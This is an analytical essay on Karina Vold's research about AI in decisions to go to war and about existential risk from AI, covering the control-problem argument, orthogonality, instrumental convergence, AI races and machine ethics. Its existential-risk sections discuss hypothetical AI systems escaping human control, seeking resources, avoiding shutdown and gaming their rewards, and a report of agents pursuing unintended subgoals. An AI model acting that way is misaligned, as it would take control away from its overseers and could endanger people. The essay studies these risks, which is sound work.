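In *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming*, published in 2024, Vold argued that AI could help government leaders decide whether to go to war by improving abilities such as memory, planning and mind-modelling, which means working out what other people believe and intend. Leaders have to make these decisions with incomplete information, often quickly, and they cannot practise them as people practise Go or try again if they are wrong. Vold was writing about systems that inform a human decision, not autonomous weapons, and she expected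 such systems to give a strategic advantage to those who used them successfully.

Such a system might remind a leader how a rival government behaved in an earlier crisis, or set out what could follow from a blockade. It might also suggest that troop movements that look like preparations for an attack are a response to fear of being attacked. In each case the leader still decides, but considers something they might otherwise have missed.

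Vold wrote the article for a research project on AI and the decision to go to war, led from the Australian National University and funded by Australia's Department of Defence. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025) collects policy briefs by the project's researchers. Two of these researchers, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, used thought experiments about Cold War crises to argue that AI could help leaders recognise when an adversary was acting out of fear, and when their own actions had contributed to that fear. The thought experiments make this plausible, but they cannot show that a real system would have interpreted Soviet leaders correctly.

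Vold emphasised strategic advantage, but her brief also urged caution. As in her work on AI extenders, she wanted rules to cover systems that assist people as well as autonomous ones, with continual monitoring in case a system changed or failed. She also warned that such systems could weaken decision-makers' moral skills and undermine responsibility for their decisions.

She then looked more closely at military commanders, who advise political leaders on what force could achieve. In a 2025 article, she argued that commanders under pressure rely heavily on intuition, and that AI should sharpen it instead of replacing it. According to Erskine and Miller's summary of her proposals in *Computer says, “war”* (2026), AI could narrow down and rank possible courses of action, help commanders picture the situation, and reduce the effects of tiredness and emotional strain. To help reduce these effects,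 Vold suggested wearable devices that track signs such as heart rate and lack of sleep, but acknowledged that they could feel like surveillance if commanders had not freely agreed to them.

Vold asked only whether these systems could bring any benefits, since if there were none, the risks would be reason enough not to use them. She did not recommend using any of them, and left her readers to weigh the benefits against the risks. She accepted that someone could agree with her about all the benefits and still want to keep AI out of such decisions.

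This is a reasonable way to limit an article, but the benefits and risks are harder to separate than it implies. A ranked list of options saves time because the commander does not have to examine the options ranked low. If the best option is among those, the commander misses it for the same reason. A similar problem follows from Vold's account of intuition, which she explained people develop through long practice in a particular field, with chances to fail and to work out why. A commander who always starts from the machine's list gets less practice at thinking of options, and so may lose some of the intuition that the system was meant to support.

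Other members of the project were mainly concerned about over-reliance. Erskine and Miller warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without question, and of the loss of skill that can follow. Keeping a human in charge of the final decision does not remove the danger, because that person may simply approve recommendations they cannot check. Erskine and Miller also claimed that current AI systems have no understanding or judgement. That claim is more contentious, but the warning does not depend on it, because people may defer even more readily to a system that is nearly always right.

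Neil Renic, a specialist in the ethics of war, thought that AI could also lead people to ask the wrong questions. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) considered the principle that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success. Someone has to decide what counts as success before a machine can calculate its probability. His example was NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya. A good system would surely have predicted the quick military victory, but the country then collapsed politically. Renic also pointed to the Vietnam War, in which American officials relied on enemy body counts and underestimated their opponents' will to fight.

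Human leaders made both of those mistakes without AI, and Renic admitted the human record is dismal. Vold could reply that a well-designed system might have prompted leaders to consider what would happen in Libya after the victory. That would meet the objection if leaders had wanted to know. Renic's stronger point is that numbers can give leaders false confidence, so they stop asking questions the system was not built to answer.

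There is little direct evidence about how leaders would behave. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at the American Army and Naval War Colleges for the project. They generally trusted AI, but how much depended on factors such as human oversight, the system's precision and whether its use was lethal. The survey does not show whether they would notice a bad recommendation in a crisis, when they were tired and had an hour to decide.

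Several of the briefs that Erskine collected contain practical suggestions. The sociologist Jenny Davis wanted senior military and intelligence experts to remain the core decision-makers, with basic training in AI and regular assessment of their own expertise. She did not think technicians who understood only the software could replace them. Renic proposed using virtual reality exercises to find out how fast a decision process can run before people can no longer think ethically or overrule the system. Researchers could use the same exercises to test Vold's proposals by giving some commanders a system that occasionally makes serious mistakes and comparing their decisions with those of commanders who have no AI.

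## Existential risk, machine values and machine consciousness

### Direct and indirect risks

Vold's main work on existential risk is *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*. In her statement for the Future of Life Institute, she said that she and Harris wrote it in 2019, when academics still needed some convincing that AI posed such a risk, and that they also meant it for teaching. They therefore spelled out reasoning that they thought defenders of this view had rarely made explicit, and raised objections as they went.

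Some researchers count the collapse of civilisation or suffering on an astronomical scale as existential risks, along with extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Vold and Harris mostly discussed extinction because it is the least disputed case.

A catastrophe can cause extinction directly, by killing everyone, or indirectly, by leaving survivors unable to carry on. A deadly burst of gamma rays hitting the whole planet would kill everyone directly. The explosions in a nuclear war probably would not kill everyone, but the war could make so much land uninhabitable that the survivors ran out of essential resources over the following years. Vold and Harris thought AI was more likely to cause extinction indirectly.

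They set out only to assess the arguments. They declined to assign probabilities because there are no past cases from which to estimate them.

### The control problem argument

The control problem is the possibility that people could not control an AI system with a large enough advantage over them. Vold and Harris's argument that it could threaten humanity has four premises (P) and three conclusions (C):

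- P1: It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other intelligence, human or not.
- P2: People may not be able to control a system that has such an advantage over them.
- C1: So it is possible to build an AI system that people cannot control.
- P3: How capable an AI system is does not settle what goals it has.
- C2: So it is possible to build an AI system that people cannot control and whose goals do not align with human values.
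- P4: AI systems are likely to converge on certain subgoals that conflict with human interests.
- C3: So it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat to humanity.

The traditional argument for P1 is that there could be an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. David Chalmers listed things that might prevent this, such as the system having no motive to improve itself or each improvement bringing a smaller gain than the last. Vold and Harris concluded that an intelligence explosion is possible but not inevitable, which is enough for P1. They added that P1 may not depend on one, since people have their own reasons to keep improving AI.

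The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is central to the subject, used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean enough power to dominate the world. Vold and Harris used it to mean only abilities well above human level in some relevant area. Their definition makes P1 easier to accept but P2 harder to accept, because a machine can be far better than people at something and still be easy to switch off.

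To support P2, they gave the example of gorillas, whose future now depends more on humans than on gorillas because humans are more intelligent. They also pointed to AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, in which some of the program's moves surprised even its engineers. But the engineers could have stopped the program at any point, so the example shows that people can fail to predict a system without losing control of it. In more dangerous settings, failing to predict a system can lead to losing control of it, because people may not realise that anything is wrong until it is too late to intervene.

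P3 applies Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to AI. Vold and Harris illustrated the danger with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. It develops a very fast catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. The machine has no malice and need not be conscious to cause this harm.

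Critics such as Steven Pinker find it incredible that a superintelligent machine would pursue a goal so stupidly. Vold and Harris replied with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be the case from facts alone, so a system might know every fact and never reach a moral conclusion. This defends the orthogonality thesis, but C2 seems to need a stronger claim. If ability and goals are logically independent, a very capable system could have terrible goals without contradiction, but that doesn't show that anyone could build one with real training methods, or would be at all likely to.

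P4 draws on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as gaining resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the resources people need to survive. But the thesis supports only part of P4. A system that proves theorems might seek money to buy more computing power, but this conflicts with human interests only if it seeks a great deal of money or would steal it.

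C3 does not really need P4, because if any goal can go with any level of ability, a system whose goal is to kill people is possible. P4 has more bearing on how likely a disaster is, because it implies that even harmless-looking goals could lead a system to compete with people, but Vold and Harris concluded only that a dangerous system is possible.

Yet they called the danger "a (very) low probability risk", despite declining to assign probabilities. They said the risk depended on what would motivate an advanced AI and how much it could change in the world, but they estimated neither. Their argument is only that the danger is possible, which doesn't establish how likely it is.

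Vold and Harris also described the risk as indirect, because none of their scenarios involved an AI directly eliminating the whole population. This is hard to reconcile with Russell's example, in which a machine removes the oxygen everyone breathes. That would kill people as directly as a poison in the atmosphere, which they gave as an example of a direct risk. They seem to have treated "direct" as if it meant "deliberate". In another scenario, an AI wipes out humanity to prevent interference, and they suggested that such a decision would require something like consciousness. But by their own account, a system can harm people simply because doing so serves its goal.

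### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argued that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reduced the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accepted both premises but thought the conclusion did not follow, because the first is about general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end.

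Müller and Cannon argued that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout does not help. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes change them. A system with far greater general intelligence should be able to do the same, so it might not keep a terrible goal. Instrumental intelligence, on the other hand, may not be enough to make a system dangerous. A Go program has plenty of it but considers nothing beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They asked why a system that could work this out would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

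The mathematician Olle Häggström gave the best reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), where he argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent paperclip maker could consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. But its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce, so it would nearly always keep its own. It could also understand that killing people causes suffering, and not care.

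Häggström accepted that a superintelligent AI might give up making paperclips in one case, if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubted that all three conditions hold, but admitted that his reply was slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal. He thought this possibility lowered the risk without removing it, and put the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe over the next century at roughly 10 per cent.

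His reply shows that being able to reflect on a goal does not guarantee a better one. Human history suggests the same. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini pointed out that people with general intelligence have threatened large parts of humanity without the kind of moral self-examination that Müller and Cannon expected of an AI.

The objection applies less to Vold and Harris's version of the argument, because their version allows for an AI with an advantage in only some areas. A system in charge of military decisions could be disastrous even if it could think about little else. Müller and Cannon accepted that purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage, but they did not think this was the danger the standard argument describes.

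### Races and weapons

Vold and Harris gave two other ways in which AI could threaten humanity. One is a race between companies or countries to build it, which could lead developers to spend less on safety. Bostrom imagined a team that can add a vital control mechanism only once its system is nearly finished. If its rivals are close behind, the team may lose its lead by stopping to add the mechanism. It may also lose its lead by using a safe version of the system that runs more slowly than the unsafe one. A team with a long lead can take these precautions and stay ahead, so a close race is more dangerous.

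A race could also lead to war, which need not involve any AI. A government that expects a rival to gain a permanent technological advantage may attack first, and talk of an "AI race" encourages countries to see each other as enemies.

The third danger is to nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side knowing that the other could strike back after an attack. Missile submarines make this possible because they are hard to find. If AI helped a country track its rival's submarines, using underwater drones and better analysis of surveillance data, the rival might feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. It might feel the same pressure if it mistakenly believed that its submarines could be tracked.

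The other pathway is weaponization. Someone might use AI to design a deadly airborne virus or to hack into the systems that control nuclear missiles. Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, could make countries more willing to go to war because they would lose less by fighting. Vold and Harris also considered Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that armed drones might learn to act independently of the people controlling them. They argued that this would have to begin with a hacker, a malfunction or an intelligence explosion, so it was not a separate kind of risk.

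They judged all these risks indirect because AI would be only one link in a longer chain of events. In a nuclear war that began with a misjudgement about submarines, nuclear weapons would do the killing, and any extinction would probably result from the aftermath. They also thought these risks less specific to AI than the control problem. People can turn many technologies into weapons, and nuclear weapons have already caused arms races, whereas the problem of controlling an intelligent machine arises only with AI. This is why they gave the control problem most of their attention, although they considered the other two pathways equally important. If they are right about these risks, arms control and better communication between governments may reduce some of them as much as AI research would.

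Some of the chapter's assumptions have become outdated since 2019. Vold and Harris described AI as limited to particular tasks, and repeated Russell's point that most systems could do little harm because they worked only in virtual worlds or laboratories. By 2026, AI agents were doing many kinds of work on real computers connected to the internet. Vold and Harris also doubted that the tricks simple systems used to score well showed how more intelligent ones would behave. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation of OpenAI's agents by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found far more capable systems pursuing subgoals that nobody had intended. The evidence on races is more mixed. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training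 its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so competition does not rule out a pause. But as Bostrom's reasoning would lead one to expect, Amodei called even this delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

### The trouble with human values

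Vold and Harris thought that giving powerful AI human values, an obvious way to make it safe, is much harder than it sounds. People disagree about values and are often confused about their own, and a list of values that leaves out something important could be disastrous. People are also bad at saying what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, but he didn't intend this to include his food. Russell and Peter Norvig gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up. It can earn the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

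Even a machine that copied human values perfectly might be dangerous, because people often treat each other and other animals terribly. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, Price and Vold (2018) argued that AI should therefore be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman. People find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers, for example, and a powerful AI that learned to do the same would threaten even those who taught it.

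Price and Vold saw two problems. People would have to tell the machines what to aim for, though they are confused about this themselves. And if the machines succeeded, people might lose some of their autonomy. An AI might allocate a hospital's resources more fairly and efficiently than the senior doctors, but the doctors would lose some of their discretion. Price and Vold admitted that losing the freedom to behave badly is not always bad, and gave the abolition of slavery as an example. They worried more about a future in which machines restrict people's choices so skilfully that nobody notices.

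They expected superintelligent machines to be better than people at finding higher moral standards. The orthogonality thesis implies that this would be true only of machines that were already trying to find them. Success would also be hard to recognise. If such a machine recommended something that most people found abhorrent, they would have only their own imperfect values to help them decide whether it had made a moral discovery or a mistake.

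*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, which Vold wrote with Cambridge colleagues including Cave and Nyrup, is about whether machines should do moral reasoning at all. It appeared online in 2018 and in print in 2019. The paper distinguishes machines that behave acceptably from machines that can reason about ethics. A cash machine behaves acceptably because its designers limit who can withdraw money and how much, so it does not have to think about theft.

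Moral reasoning is useful in a machine when its designers cannot write a rule for every situation. A care robot may have to decide whether to keep reminding a patient to take her medicine, which could protect her health but disregard her wishes. Cave and colleagues thought that a machine able to reason about this might make better decisions and explain them. It might also help people with their own moral thinking, for example by pointing out that ordering a steak conflicts with their commitment to fighting climate change.

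They described four risks. The machine might reason badly, or a hacker might corrupt it, and its skill at explaining itself could then make bad decisions sound convincing. One company's values might spread around the world through its software, even if nobody intended this. The abilities that let a machine reason about ethics might also give it moral claims of its own, such as a right not to be switched off. People who left moral decisions to machines might lose the ability to make them. The machines would probably handle the routine cases and pass the hardest ones, sometimes at very short notice, to people who were out of practice.

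The last risk resembles Vold's worry about AI extenders, but with worse consequences. A translator who has lost some of her skill can still ask someone else whether a translation is wrong. Cave and colleagues warned that if everyone stopped making moral judgements, people might no longer know what it would mean for the machines to fail. Their evidence was thin. Their main example of lost skill was the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots responded poorly when the plane stalled, and flying a plane may not be much like making a moral judgement. They concluded that machine ethics was worth pursuing only if people could manage the risks, perhaps by restricting it to uses where little could go wrong.

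### Consciousness, agency and optimism

In 2018 Cave and colleagues worried that people might create machines that had real moral claims. More recently, Vold has warned that people might too easily come to believe that machines have such claims. In her 2025 interview with the University of Toronto, she said that researchers use psychological terms about AI in ways that are "sometimes too fast and loose". Scientists who study animals need careful experiments before they can say that a lobster feels pain or a raven is curious, and she wanted similar care with AI. If people get used to thinking of AI systems as conscious, or as agents, they may give them rights and protections that other species do not have.

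The word "agent" is especially confusing because computer scientists and philosophers use it differently. Computer scientists may apply it to anything that takes in information and acts. Many philosophers reserve it for beings that act on beliefs and desires, and some think this requires consciousness. An engineer may therefore call a program an agent without making any claim about its mind, but a member of the public could easily mistake this for such a claim.

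Vold's comparison with animals is a good argument for applying the same standard of evidence to animals and AI systems. It does not show that AI systems lack consciousness, and she did not claim that it did. It also does not settle what people should do about the difference in treatment, since protecting animals better would remove that difference. These questions make little difference to the control problem, which does not depend on a machine being conscious.

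She takes warnings about AI getting out of control seriously but generally considers herself a techno-optimist. The possible benefits of AI mentioned in the interview included curing diseases and addressing climate change. These views are compatible, since someone can think AI will probably do a great deal of good and still want to prevent an unlikely disaster, especially one from which humanity could not recover.

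She also has doubts about the instrumental convergence thesis, part of the argument she helped to set out. In her statement for the Future of Life Institute, she listed the strength of the thesis and the evidence for it among her research interests. The usual case for it is that money, knowledge and continued existence are useful for almost any purpose. Bales and colleagues reviewed several objections. Peter Salib argued that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure that its successor would share its goals. J. Dmitri Gallow found the thesis plausible for some subgoals but not for others. Ben Goertzel pointed out that the goals that matter are the ones future systems actually have, which will depend on how people build and train them.

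Goertzel's point suggests that, to get better evidence, researchers would have to train capable systems to pursue a wide range of goals, including modest ones, and see how many of them tried to gain resources or avoid being switched off. Examples of AI systems seeking things that nobody intended are not enough, because the thesis is that systems with very different goals would seek the same things.
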